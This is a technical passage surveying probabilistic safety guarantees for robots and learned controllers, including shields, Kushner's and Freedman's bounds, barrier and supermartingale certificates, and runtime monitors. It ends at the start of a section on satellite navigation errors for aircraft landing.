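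They also prove that no shield can keep every policy within a risk limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose the risk limit is 50% and a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has one harmless action and one fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. But the shield's decision depends only on the room the robot has entered, so if it leaves both policies alone, it must also allow a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms, which is certain to fail.

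A shield can still be safe if the room where it allows the fatal action is fixed in advance. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step, either from records of past behaviour or while the robot is running. These shields guarantee that the limit is met and block less than other safe shields, but a permissive one may need a very large set of records.

### Learning which transitions are possible

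Without a model, the learner has to discover the dangerous actions itself. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give an algorithm that rules out an action the first time it causes damage, or when it leads to a state where every action is already ruled out. For the robot with the faulty "back", the algorithm rules out "short" after 10 tries on average, "go" after 100 and "back" after 1,000, with one fall for each. It then rules out "long" without a fall, because "long" leads to B.

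The algorithm finds all the unsafe actions in a finite expected time, but the bound on this time is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability. Castellano and colleagues accept that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training. Their basic algorithm can try any action in any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

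A second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), allows a fixed budget of damage that the system must never exceed. The smallest budget that makes action $a$ safe in state $s$ satisfies

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}}\left[d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a')\right],$$

where $d$ is one if the transition to $s'$ can cause damage and zero otherwise. A budget of zero gives the kind of safety considered so far.

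With a larger budget, the policy has to keep track of the damage so far. Suppose each use of an action earns a reward and causes one unit of damage. With a budget of five, the best policy uses the action five times and then stops. If only the average damage had to stay within five, the policy in the paper would continue with probability 5/6 each time, and the damage would exceed five units in about a third of runs.

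The formula for $k$ takes a maximum over the possible next states and contains no probabilities, so the learner only has to find out which transitions can happen. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then by the paper's bound, about 8,800 tries of each action are enough to find all of the robot's transitions with 99% confidence. Without a known lower bound on the probabilities, no number of tries can guarantee that confidence.

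### When rounding creates a false guarantee

The same sensitivity causes trouble when engineers apply these methods to systems with continuous states. They can divide the corridor from the earlier sections into small cells, treat each cell as a state, and compute the probabilities of moving between cells. Suppose their program then drops every probability below one in a billion to save memory.

With Gaussian gusts and seven standard deviations of room on each side, the centring policy has a risk of 1 in 390 billion per step. The program drops this risk, deletes no states, and reports that the drone can stay in the corridor forever with probability one, when the drone is actually certain to leave eventually. Ordinary rounding can cause the same error. With ten standard deviations of room, the chance of staying inside for one step is so close to one that double-precision arithmetic stores it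 as exactly one.

A conservative program adds all the probability it drops to the probability of failure. The deletion method then correctly finds no region of certain safety, but the program can still give a useful bound on the risk over a limited time. If it drops at most a billionth of the probability at each step, the computed risk for a one-hour flight of 360,000 steps is too high by at most 0.036 percentage points.

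## A walking robot on a narrow path: failure bounds over a fixed number of steps

Dividing the state space into cells is practical for a drone in a corridor, whose state has only one or two coordinates. A four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom has 36 coordinates, a position and a velocity for each degree of freedom, and dividing each coordinate into ten would make $10^{36}$ cells. Engineers therefore often look for a *certificate*, a function of the state whose average change over one step can be used to prove a bound on the probability of failure over many steps.

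### Ville's inequality

Imagine a gambler who starts with 10 coins, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt. Whatever games and stakes the gambler picks, the chance of ever holding 100 coins is at most 10%. The gambler's fortune is a supermartingale, since it never rises on average, and it is never negative. For any such quantity $W_k$, *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, gives

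$$P(W_k \text{ ever reaches } \lambda) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

To prove it, suppose the gambler stops once the fortune reaches $\lambda$. The average fortune is still at most $W_0$, and it is at least $\lambda$ times the probability of having stopped. The result is the "standard inequality" used earlier in the bound for a drone retreating from a single wall and in the proof for reciprocal barriers.

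### Kushner's bound

Suppose a robot walks along a path one metre wide. Let $y$ be its sideways distance from the middle in metres, and let

$$h = 1 - 4y^2.$$

The function $h$ is 1 in the middle of the path, 0 at either edge and negative beyond. It is a *discrete-time barrier function*, the step-by-step version of the earlier barriers, if the policy would, without noise, keep the next value of $h$ at least $\alpha$ times its current value, for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

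With unbounded noise, no policy can ensure this at every step. In their 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues require it only on average, with a constant $\delta$ that may be positive or negative (and is not the risk per step of earlier sections):

$$E[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \ge \alpha h(x_k) + \delta.$$

They also require $h$ to have an upper limit $M$, which is 1 on the path. Their bound restates a theorem that Harold Kushner published in 1967, and they prove two lemmas that Kushner had only stated.

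The case $\delta = 0$ takes a few lines. For a horizon of $K$ steps, define

$$W_k = \alpha^{-K}M - \alpha^{-k}h(x_k).$$

Up to step $K$ this is never negative, because $h$ is at most $M$, and the condition on $h$ ensures that it does not rise on average. If the robot steps off the path, $h$ is negative and $W_k$ exceeds $\alpha^{-K}M$. Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(\tau \le K) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

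A positive $\delta$ improves the bound by replacing $\alpha$ with $\alpha + \delta/M$. A negative one adds $\frac{|\delta|}{M}\cdot\frac{1-\alpha^K}{1-\alpha}$.

The robot starts 16 centimetres from the middle of the path, where $h = 0.9$, with $\alpha = 0.999$ and $\delta = 0$. The table compares Kushner's bound with a linear bound, $1 - (h(x_0) - cK)/M$, which assumes that $h$ falls by at most a constant $c$ per step on average. Here $c = 0.001$.

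| Steps | Kushner's bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 19% | 20% |
| 500 | 45% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 67% | none |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | none |

Kushner's bound tends to one as the number of steps grows, as any valid bound must on a path of limited width under constant Gaussian noise. It also starts at 10%, although the robot is certainly on the path at step zero. For the chance that the robot strays 71 centimetres from the middle instead of 50, the same theorem gives a bound of 10% over 100 steps and 42% over 1,000.

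The linear bound is useless from step 900 onwards. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas applied Ville's inequality to safety over unlimited time, where $c$ has to be zero. Steinhardt and Tedrake, who also drew on Kushner's work, then allowed a positive $c$, but only over a finite horizon. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces this development. Cosner and colleagues criticise the bound's linear growth.

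### Why the bound can be so loose

Suppose each step adds an independent Gaussian sideways error with a variance of 2.5 square centimetres (a standard deviation of about 1.6 centimetres). Two very different policies satisfy the condition with $\alpha = 0.999$ and $\delta = 0$. At every step, one steers for the middle, while the other removes only 0.05% of the robot's distance from it.

The first policy has more than 31 standard deviations of room on each side, and its chance of leaving the path within 1,000 steps is below one in $10^{200}$. For the second policy, a rough calculation gives a chance of just under 60%. Kushner's 67% bound must hold for both policies, so it is fairly tight for the second but so far above the first policy's actual risk that it is nearly useless there.

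A different choice of $h$, $\exp(1000y^2)$, separates them. Under the centring policy, it averages about 1.4 after every step, while at the edge of the path it equals $e^{250}$. With this function, even the linear argument bounds the chance of leaving the path within 1,000 steps by less than one in $10^{97}$. The criticism of linear growth is therefore fair only when both methods use the same $h$.

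Steinhardt and Tedrake used exponential functions. Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* that these are difficult to find because the search leads to hard optimisation problems. They work in continuous time with polynomials and let the scale of the certificate change over time. Their bound on the chance of being unsafe at a particular moment can then shrink exponentially, but their bound on the chance of ever having been unsafe does not.

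Fushimi and colleagues give a general theorem for Gaussian noise that allows any non-negative function of $h$ and time, provided that it decreases as $h$ increases and does not rise on average while the robot is safe. The controller also has to compute the function's expected next value quickly, which in practice rules out most candidates.

### The cost of using the average position

At each step, the controllers of Cosner and colleagues choose the command closest to an ordinary planner's output among those that meet the safety condition. That condition contains the average of $h$ over all possible errors, which differs from the value of $h$ at the average next position, although the latter is much easier to compute.

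By *Jensen's inequality*, the average of a function that curves downwards, like $h$ on the path, is at most the function's value at the average. An error to either side of the middle reduces $h$, so noise with variance $\sigma^2$ lowers $h$ by $4\sigma^2$ on average, or 0.001 in the example. A controller that doesn't account for this reduction overestimates its safety at every step.

Cosner and colleagues bound the difference by

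$$\psi = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{cov}(d)),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of $h$ and the trace is the total variance of the disturbance $d$. Their corrected controller subtracts a constant $c_J$ from $h$ at the average next position before checking that the result is at least $\alpha h$. Kushner's bound then applies with $\delta = c_J - \psi$. In the example, the full correction gives $\delta = 0$ and the figures in the table. Leaving it out gives $\delta = -0.001$, which raises the bound from 19% to 28% over 100 steps and makes it useless over 1,000.

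### Pendulum, square and path

Cosner and colleagues tested their controllers only in simulation. In the simplest test, a point that would drift two units per step without control had to stay between −1 and 1. They ran 500 one-second trials with noise of up to 0.2 units.

They next balanced an inverted pendulum with 100 commands a second. The safe set was an ellipse of angles and speeds that allowed a tilt of up to 30 degrees at rest. They simulated 500 one-second runs from each starting state in a grid. For a pendulum that starts upright and at rest, their formula gives an upper bound of about 31% on the probability of failure within one second. They describe the bounds as conservative compared with the simulated failure rates.

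In the third test, a planner pushed a mass hard towards the right wall of a unit square while a random force acted on it 20 times a second. The square's corners make $h$ unsuitable for the Jensen formula, so the controller used a smooth approximation of $h$ that errs on the safe side. Over 500 runs, the mass left the square less often and by less than it did under a controller that ignored the noise. Cosner and colleagues again found the bound "quite conservative" and listed tighter bounds as future work.

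The last test was the narrow path, seven metres long and one metre wide. The robot was a detailed simulation of the Unitree A1, a four-legged machine with 12 motors, and random disturbances to its position and velocity stood in for rough ground. Three controllers each made 50 walks:

- The planner alone, which walked forward at 0.2 metres per second and turned to face along the path, made the largest excursions.
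- The planner with a standard barrier, which ignored the noise, did better.
- The planner with the Jensen correction left the path least often and by the smallest distances.

Cosner and colleagues plot these walks but do not count how many left the path, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The guarantee for these walks is very weak. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the value used, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 63% after 100 steps, even if the robot starts in the middle of the path. A seven-metre walk takes 35 seconds, which at ten commands a second would be 350 steps, and the bound would reach 97%. The largest $\alpha$ compatible with the correction is about 0.998, which would still give a bound of 54% for the same walk.

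The theorem also assumes independent disturbances with a known distribution. Cosner and colleagues estimated the mean and variance from 15 minutes of walking under the planner alone, and treated the difference between the full robot and their three-coordinate model as part of the noise. That difference probably repeats with the robot's gait, which would make the disturbances dependent. The walks are good evidence that the correction helps, but they hardly test the bound.

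### Limiting the size of each error

Ville's inequality uses only averages, and it needs an upper limit on $h$. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace it with an inequality that David Freedman proved in 1975. It needs no upper limit, so $h$ can simply be the distance to an obstacle. In exchange, $h$ must never fall more than some $J$ below its predicted average in one step, and the variance of its next value, given the past, must be at most some $s^2$. With $\ell = \alpha^K h(x_0)/J$ and $v = s^2K/J^2$, the result is

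$$P(\tau \le K) \le \left(\frac{v}{\ell+v}\right)^{\ell+v} e^{\ell}.$$

The limit $J$ excludes Gaussian noise, but the distribution can otherwise have any shape.

Suppose a robot is one metre from a wall and its distance from the wall does not fall on average ($\alpha = 1$). Let $J$ be 10 centimetres and $s$ be 3 centimetres. Freedman's inequality then bounds the chance of hitting the wall within 100 steps by 1.5%. If the distance could never exceed two metres, Ville's inequality would also give a bound, of 50%. For a plain random walk, the actual chance is about 0.1%.

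Much of this gain disappears over long horizons if $\alpha$ is below one, because the factor $\alpha^K$ shrinks the starting margin. One test system in the 2024 paper keeps 99% of its state at each step and adds noise between −1 and 1. Suppose it starts on the edge of the safe set and the noise is uniform. The formula bounds the chance of getting 50 units outside the set by 1.4% over 100 steps, but by 99.7% over 400. A sharper version in the same paper, which gives less weight to early disturbances because their effects fade, lowers these bounds to 0.02% and 98%. The state settles to a standard deviation of about four units, so the true chance is practically zero in both cases. The worst-case method from the earlier section guarantees only that the state never gets more than 100 units outside.

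The main demonstration used a simplified two-legged robot that took three steps a second around a circular obstacle. Cosner and colleagues compared the bound with 5,000 simulated walks for several noise levels. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight.

### Limiting the risk at each step

Mestres and colleagues constrain a probability instead of an average. Their *probabilistic barrier functions*, from October 2025, require the next value of $h$ to be at least $\alpha h$ with probability at least $1-p$, which gives the earlier bound $(1-p)^H$. An exact check requires the full noise distribution, so they offer four tests that need less information about it. In the table, the *margin* is the next value of $h$ minus $\alpha h$.

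| Test | What the designer must know | What the command must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | the average margin and an upper limit on it | an average of at least $1-p$ times the limit |
| Cantelli | the average and variance of the margin | an average at least $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above zero |
| Hoeffding | recorded disturbances, and limits on their effect | the Markov condition on the recorded average, with an allowance for sampling error |
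| Scenario | recorded disturbances from any distribution | a non-negative margin for every one of them |

These tests become demanding when $p$ is small. Cantelli's test requires an average margin of three standard deviations for $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 for $p = 10^{-6}$, although 4.75 would be enough in the second case if the margin were known to be Gaussian. At 99% confidence and with a one-component disturbance, the scenario test needs 113 recorded disturbances for $p = 0.1$ and about 11 million for $p = 10^{-6}$. It also requires the margin to be a concave function of the command.

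Mestres and colleagues simulated a simple model of a robot on the same one-metre path, with 400 walks of 20 steps for each method. They set $p = 0.1$, which guarantees only that at most 88% of walks fail, but far fewer failed under all four tests. The more cautious tests stopped finding any acceptable command at lower noise levels. Markov's test stopped at a standard deviation of 3 centimetres per step, Hoeffding's at 13, Cantelli's at 16 and the scenario test at 21. The 2023 controller based on averages kept finding commands until the noise reached 25 centimetres, but it missed the safety target, which it was not designed to meet.

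These simulations used Gaussian noise, which could lower $h$ by any amount, so strictly the Hoeffding guarantee did not apply to them.

They then used the Hoeffding test on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree GO2, on a course three metres long and one metre wide. The robot had to cross a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered with slippery plates at about one metre per second. It consistently slid out of the safe set both with the planner alone and with a barrier that ignored the noise. With the Hoeffding test, using 5,000 recorded steps to estimate the disturbances, it stayed inside in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show the method working outside a simulator.

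### How far a certificate is from the truth

A backward calculation gives the exact failure probability for a fixed policy. It starts by assigning the value 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to every safe state. Each round then replaces the value of every safe state with the expected value at the next state. After $K$ rounds, each state's value is the probability of failing within $K$ steps from that state.

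This is dynamic programming, and it usually takes too much computation when there are many coordinates. Chen, Li and Yin (2025) show in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* that the usual certificates are functions that stay above these exact values in every round. Older conditions ensured this at the unsafe states by restricting the certificate's constants more than necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that checking those states in the first and last rounds is enough.

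Their method still requires a known noise distribution and searches for polynomial certificates. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the computer tries to write it as a sum of squares, which it can do efficiently for small problems.

In the main example, the state starts at −0.9, is multiplied at each step by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5, and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. The new condition lowers the best bound on the failure probability only slightly, from 59.03% to 58.91%. The exact probability is 23.21%, most of it from the first step. The new condition helps more when the designer picks the certificate's growth constant badly. At one setting, it gives a bound of 59%, compared with 74% for the older condition. In a second example, a random walk over 20 steps, the best bound is 19% with either condition, while the true risk is about 4% by a rough calculation.

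A large upper bound on the probability of failure may mean that the system is dangerous or only that the proof is weak. A lower bound can distinguish the two. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives one by reversing the inequalities that Chen and colleagues use. It assumes independent disturbances with a known distribution, but drops an earlier requirement that the certificate be bounded, so polynomials can serve as certificates for safe sets of unlimited size.

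In one example, Xue and colleagues consider a random walk with uniform steps between −1 and 1 that starts 0.9 units from a single wall and lasts ten steps. They prove that it hits or crosses the wall with probability at least 48.6%, and simulation gives 52.1%. They used a polynomial of degree 14 to get this bound; with degree 4, the bound was practically zero.

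## Learned controllers with safety bounds for unlimited time

The bounds for walking robots all weakened as the number of steps grew. A certificate for unlimited time has to work without a step count. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, gives the conditions in a simple form. Let $V$ be a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average while the system is safe:

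$$E[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le V(x_t).$$

Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(\text{ever leaving the safe set}) \le V(x_0).$$

For the earlier drone whose noise shrinks near the middle of the corridor, let $V$ be the square of its distance from the middle, with the wall at distance 1. If the drone starts at distance 0.1, its chance of ever leaving the corridor is at most 1%, slightly below the 1.3% bound from adding up the risks of separate steps. The tenth power of the distance also falls on average, and using it as $V$ lowers the bound to one in ten billion.

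If exit is certain, the left-hand side of the inequality is one, so every $V$ that meets the conditions starts at 1 or above. This is the case in the corridor with constant Gaussian gusts, where no certificate gives a better bound than the constant $V = 1$, which meets all the conditions but shows only that the exit probability is at most one. Any model with a bound below one for unlimited time must therefore have some feature that this corridor lacks.

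### What makes such a bound possible

Wu and colleagues study compact safe sets, assuming continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from one distribution with bounded support. They show that the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set. The earlier theorem on Markov processes required only a set that the system stays in with probability one. Under Wu and colleagues' assumptions, if such a set is closed, no allowed disturbance can take the system out of it. If one could, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, and by the definition of support they have positive probability, so the system would not stay in the set with probability one.

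On a compact safe set, a useful bound is possible if the noise is tightly bounded, if it vanishes somewhere, or if the task ends when the system reaches a goal. If the safe set is unbounded, drift away from its edge is enough.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give an example of such drift in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*. A casino lends money without limit, and a gambler wins or loses one dollar per toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but in debt the chance of winning is only $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. From a debt of $w$ dollars, the chance of ever becoming solvent again is

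$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{w}.$$

This formula is a certificate for staying in debt. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a debt of 50 dollars, it gives a chance of about one in 23,000 of ever clearing the debt. Each toss has a bounded effect, but there is no robust invariant set because a long enough winning streak clears any debt, so only the drift makes permanent debt possible.

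### Training a controller and its certificate together

Finding $V$ is hard when the controller is a neural network. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a second network to serve as the certificate. The system has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region, and the goal is to prove that it succeeds with probability at least $p$. Their *reach-avoid supermartingale* is a non-negative function $V$ with these properties:

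- $V$ is at most 1 at every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, it falls on average by at least some fixed $\epsilon > 0$ per step.

For $p = 0.9$, $V$ would have to rise from 1 to 10 before a failure, and the probability of such a rise is at most 10%. Since $V$ cannot become negative, the constant $\epsilon$ ensures that the system takes at most $1/\epsilon$ steps on average to reach either the target or a state where $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$.

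The program trains and checks the two networks in a loop:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a first policy, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe region.
2. The program lays a grid over the state space and trains $V$ to meet the conditions at the grid points. It estimates the average next value from random samples of the noise.
3. A checker tries to prove that the conditions hold at every state, including those between the grid points.
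4. If the check fails, the program adds the offending points to the training data, retrains both networks, makes the grid finer and returns to the third step. It gives up after a time limit, three hours in the experiments.

The checker relies on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change. Let these be $L_f$ for the dynamics, $L_\pi$ for the policy and $L_V$ for the certificate, and suppose that every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point. Between a state and its grid point, $V$ changes by at most $L_V\tau$ and its average next value by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$. If $V$ falls on average by more than $K\tau$ at each grid point, where

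$$K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big),$$

then it falls everywhere in between as well. With $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $L_V = 5$, $K$ is 20, so a grid with $\tau = 0.001$ requires a fall of more than 0.02 per step.

The checker bounds the average of $V$ by dividing the range of the noise into small intervals, finding an upper limit on $V$ for each, and weighting these limits by the intervals' probabilities. It can't use random samples, because they would leave a gap in the proof. As with division into cells, the computation needed rises steeply with the number of coordinates.

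Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. For comparison, they also trained certificates only for reaching the target, then worked out what these implied about safety.

| Task | Proved probability, safety added afterwards | Proved probability, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two coordinates | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering between two obstacles | none | 90.4% |

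The noise in the linear system has a triangular distribution, which is bounded. The theory also assumes that the model never leaves a compact state space, which excludes additive Gaussian noise on any of the tasks. Xue objects that many systems have no such space. The target is a more important limitation, because the guarantee ends once the system reaches it. The pendulum could fall a second later without contradicting the proof. If there is no target, $\epsilon$ has to be zero, since a non-negative $V$ cannot keep decreasing by a fixed positive amount forever, and the conditions reduce to those at the start of this section.

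These certificates cannot prove safety with probability one, because $1/(1-p)$ is infinite when $p = 1$. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) recommends proving sure safety instead, with an ordinary barrier function that ignores the probabilities.

In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with only a fifth of the usual preliminary training. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only a certificate, the check failed on all three tasks. When they retrained the policy as well, they proved probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but the check still failed on the pendulum. The 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% in the table, even though the policy started with less training. The proved figures evidently depend on how the search goes as well as on the risk.

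High probabilities are hard to prove because they make $V$ steep. For $p = 99.9999\%$, $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so $L_V$ is large and the grid must be very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on the same certificates but uses the logarithm of $V$, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14.

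### Does a certificate always exist?

Xue proves that whenever the probability of lasting safety is at least $1-\varepsilon$, some $V$ proves it. If a search fails on such a system, a better search could therefore succeed. The exact probability of ever becoming unsafe, as a function of the starting state, is the smallest function that meets all the conditions, so in principle the method can give an exact bound.

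Computing that function is as hard as the original problem, and the function may be too irregular for a computer to represent. Suppose a policy returns the drone to the middle of the corridor at every step, and no gust can push it from there to the walls. The probability of failure is then zero inside the corridor and jumps to one outside. Polynomials and neural networks are continuous, so near the walls they can only give a bound close to one. A continuous $V$ can still prove that a drone starting in the middle is safe with probability one, if $V$ stays at zero wherever the gusts can push the drone and then rises to one at the walls. For reach-avoid tasks, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for continuous functions.

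Xue also treats lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target safely. Here $V$ must not fall on average before the system reaches the target, and it must be at most 1 in the target and at most 0 at unsafe states. These conditions alone can give a false proof. If the system never moves, $V = 1$ at every safe state satisfies them, even though a system that starts outside the target never reaches it. Xue therefore assumes that the system almost surely either reaches the target or fails, and gives Gaussian noise on a bounded safe set as a case where it does. The certificate is valid there because the noise prevents the system from staying safe forever. Without the assumption, Xue gives less weight to later arrivals, and certificates then exist for every lower bound strictly below the true probability.

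Some tasks require more than staying safe or reaching a target. A delivery drone, for example, may have to keep returning to its charger forever. Abate and Ichtchenko cover all requirements of the form "either $A$ happens only finitely often or $B$ happens infinitely often", and combinations of them. They split each requirement into reaching certain regions and then staying there. For systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a certificate exists whenever the requirement holds with probability one. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates can come as close to that probability as desired.

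In the casino, every gambler ends up in permanent debt with probability one. A gambler who plays a fair game without limit almost surely falls into debt eventually, though the average wait is infinite. Each time this happens, the debt is permanent with probability at least $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 18% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) obtain certificates from the value functions that many reinforcement learning methods already estimate. A policy's *value function* is the expected sum of its future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If the policy earns 1 per step at the goal and nothing elsewhere, its value rises on average until the system reaches the goal. Subtracting the value from its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, gives a non-negative function that falls on average.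 If the mean time to reach the goal is at most $H$ steps, the average fall is at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ per step, which is 0.0037 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$.

The theorem applies only to policies that already meet the requirement with probability one, and to their exact value functions. A learned value function contains errors, so a program still has to check it. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on small grid worlds, where they could compute the values exactly.

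They also assume that the system almost surely reaches either $B$ or a region from which it will never meet $A$ or $B$ again, and they call this equivalent to the requirement itself. The two are equivalent with finitely many states, but the casino is a counterexample in general, because almost every gambler there ends in permanent debt even though recovery from any debt has positive probability.

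### Unknown probabilities

All these methods require knowing the exact noise distribution. Mallik and Žikelić allow some of its parameters to be unknown within given limits. They treat these parameters as extra state variables that stay constant, and look for one $V$ that works for all the allowed values.

In their running example, the state starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a control of up to 0.6, an unknown drift $u$ and uniform noise between −0.75 and 0.25, and the state stops permanently once it leaves the range from 0 to 100. The example therefore has both bounded noise and a task that ends. For $u$ between 0.25 and 0.5, their software proves that full control brings the state to at least 90 with probability at least 90%. The state is certain to get there within 880 steps, because every step with full control moves it forward by at least 0.1.

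Their safety example is wrong as printed. They write that for $u$ between −0.25 and −0.125, the state stays at or below 90 with probability at least 10% under every policy. But with full control and $u = -0.125$, the state rises by 0.225 per step on average. Starting at 2, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of dropping below zero before it passes 90. The printed $V$ is valid only if the control never exceeds 0.375.

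### Guarantees from samples

Wu and colleagues need only independent samples of the disturbance and its exact support, which must be bounded. They first compute a robust invariant set from this support, without using probabilities. They then look for a function $h$ that is at most zero outside the safe set and positive at the starting states. $h$ must also grow by at least a factor $\gamma > 1$ per step from every safe state outside the invariant set, under every recorded disturbance.

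Since $h$ cannot exceed some maximum $H$, this growth cannot continue for long. A system that starts with $h \ge \beta$ enters the invariant set within

$$K = \lfloor \log_\gamma(H/\beta) \rfloor + 1$$

steps if $h$ keeps growing, and is then safe for ever. A new disturbance may break the pattern, with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step if the samples were representative. The result is

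$$P(\text{safe for ever}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^K \quad\text{with confidence at least } 1-\delta.$$

The confidence and the probability of safety describe different risks. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $K = 5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, each flight has at least an 86% chance of staying safe forever if the samples were representative, and its outcome depends on the gusts it meets. The risk that the samples were misleading is $\delta$, and it arises only once, when the engineer collects them. If they were, the 86% may be wrong for every flight of every drone that uses the certificate.

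High confidence is cheap. If $h$ has $m$ adjustable coefficients, Wu and colleagues' implementation needs

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right)$$

samples, or about 1,500 for the figures above and 15 coefficients. Another 920 samples reduce $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a billion. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten, on the other hand, takes ten times as many samples.

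In one of their examples, the safe set is a disc of radius one, and the distance $r$ from its centre follows

$$r_{t+1} = r_t\,\big|0.5 + (0.4 + r_t^2)\,d_t\big|.$$

The disturbance $d_t$ lies between −1 and 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.07. The largest robust invariant set covers a tenth of the disc. Wu and colleagues use samples to extend the guarantee to about 86% of the disc, though the lower bound on the probability of lasting safety is at least 80% in only 43% of it. For a system starting at $r = 0.45$, the bound is 94%. The actual risk from that start is below one in a million, because only a disturbance of more than 4.7 standard deviations can keep the system from entering the invariant set at the first step.

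They report nine examples in all. The largest has six coordinates, and its invariant set fills 6.5% of the safe set. The region where the safety bound is at least 80% fills 19%, and the region where it is at least 50% fills 73%.

The guarantee still depends on knowing the limits of the disturbance, and samples cannot establish them. In the disc example, 1,500 samples would usually contain no value beyond 0.3 in either direction. An engineer who took 0.3 as the limit would find that the whole disc is a robust invariant set and wrongly conclude that every starting point is surely safe.

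### When the noise model is wrong

The earlier exponential bound for the drone that starts $10\sigma$ from a single wall and retreats by half a $\sigma$ per step is also a certificate of this kind. If the gusts are Gaussian, the chance of ever touching the wall is at most one in 22,000. Suppose instead that the gusts have the same mean and standard deviation but follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, so that the chance of a large gust falls only with the cube of its size. The average of $V$ after one step is then infinite, and the certificate no longer gives a bound. A rough calculation puts the chance of touching the wall at 0.2 to 0.3%, about fifty times the Gaussian bound.

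Data from operation might reveal the error, though checking the proof again would not. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that bets against the certificate while the system runs. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it at each step on $V$ rising more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy gains on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

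One example is a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and is expected to slip back a quarter of the time. If the monitor always stakes half its money, a slip multiplies the total by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, which averages to one at the expected slip rate. If the robot starts slipping half the time, the total typically reaches 20 after about 30 steps.

Real violations are often subtler. In a simulated building with a heating loss of 12%, the best monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. In a system of water tanks with a weaker and rarer violation, no monitor raised an alarm in any of 50 runs. Giacobbe and colleagues also changed the dynamics for 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from the work on logarithmic certificates. The best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of the resulting runs.

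A monitor is least useful when the noise model is wrong about the far tail. For the retreating drone, a gust of $5\sigma$ towards the wall would be strong evidence against the Gaussian model. But under the $t$ distribution, such a gust occurs only about once in 600 steps, and most of the risk of touching the wall falls within the first 20.

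## Satellite navigation for aircraft landing: when errors have heavy tails

The Gaussian bound for the retreating drone failed because the gusts had a heavier tail than the model assumed. Aircraft that use satellite navigation to approach a runway depend on a similar assumption about measurement errors, and navigation engineers have worked for decades on how to justify it.

A satellite receiver measures its distance to several satellites and calculates its position from them. Imperfect satellite clocks, the upper atmosphere and reflections from the ground (*multipath*) add errors to these distances. An augmentation system removes part of the error. Its ground stations, whose positions are known exactly, measure the error in each signal, and the system broadcasts corrections along with a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for the error that remains in each distance.

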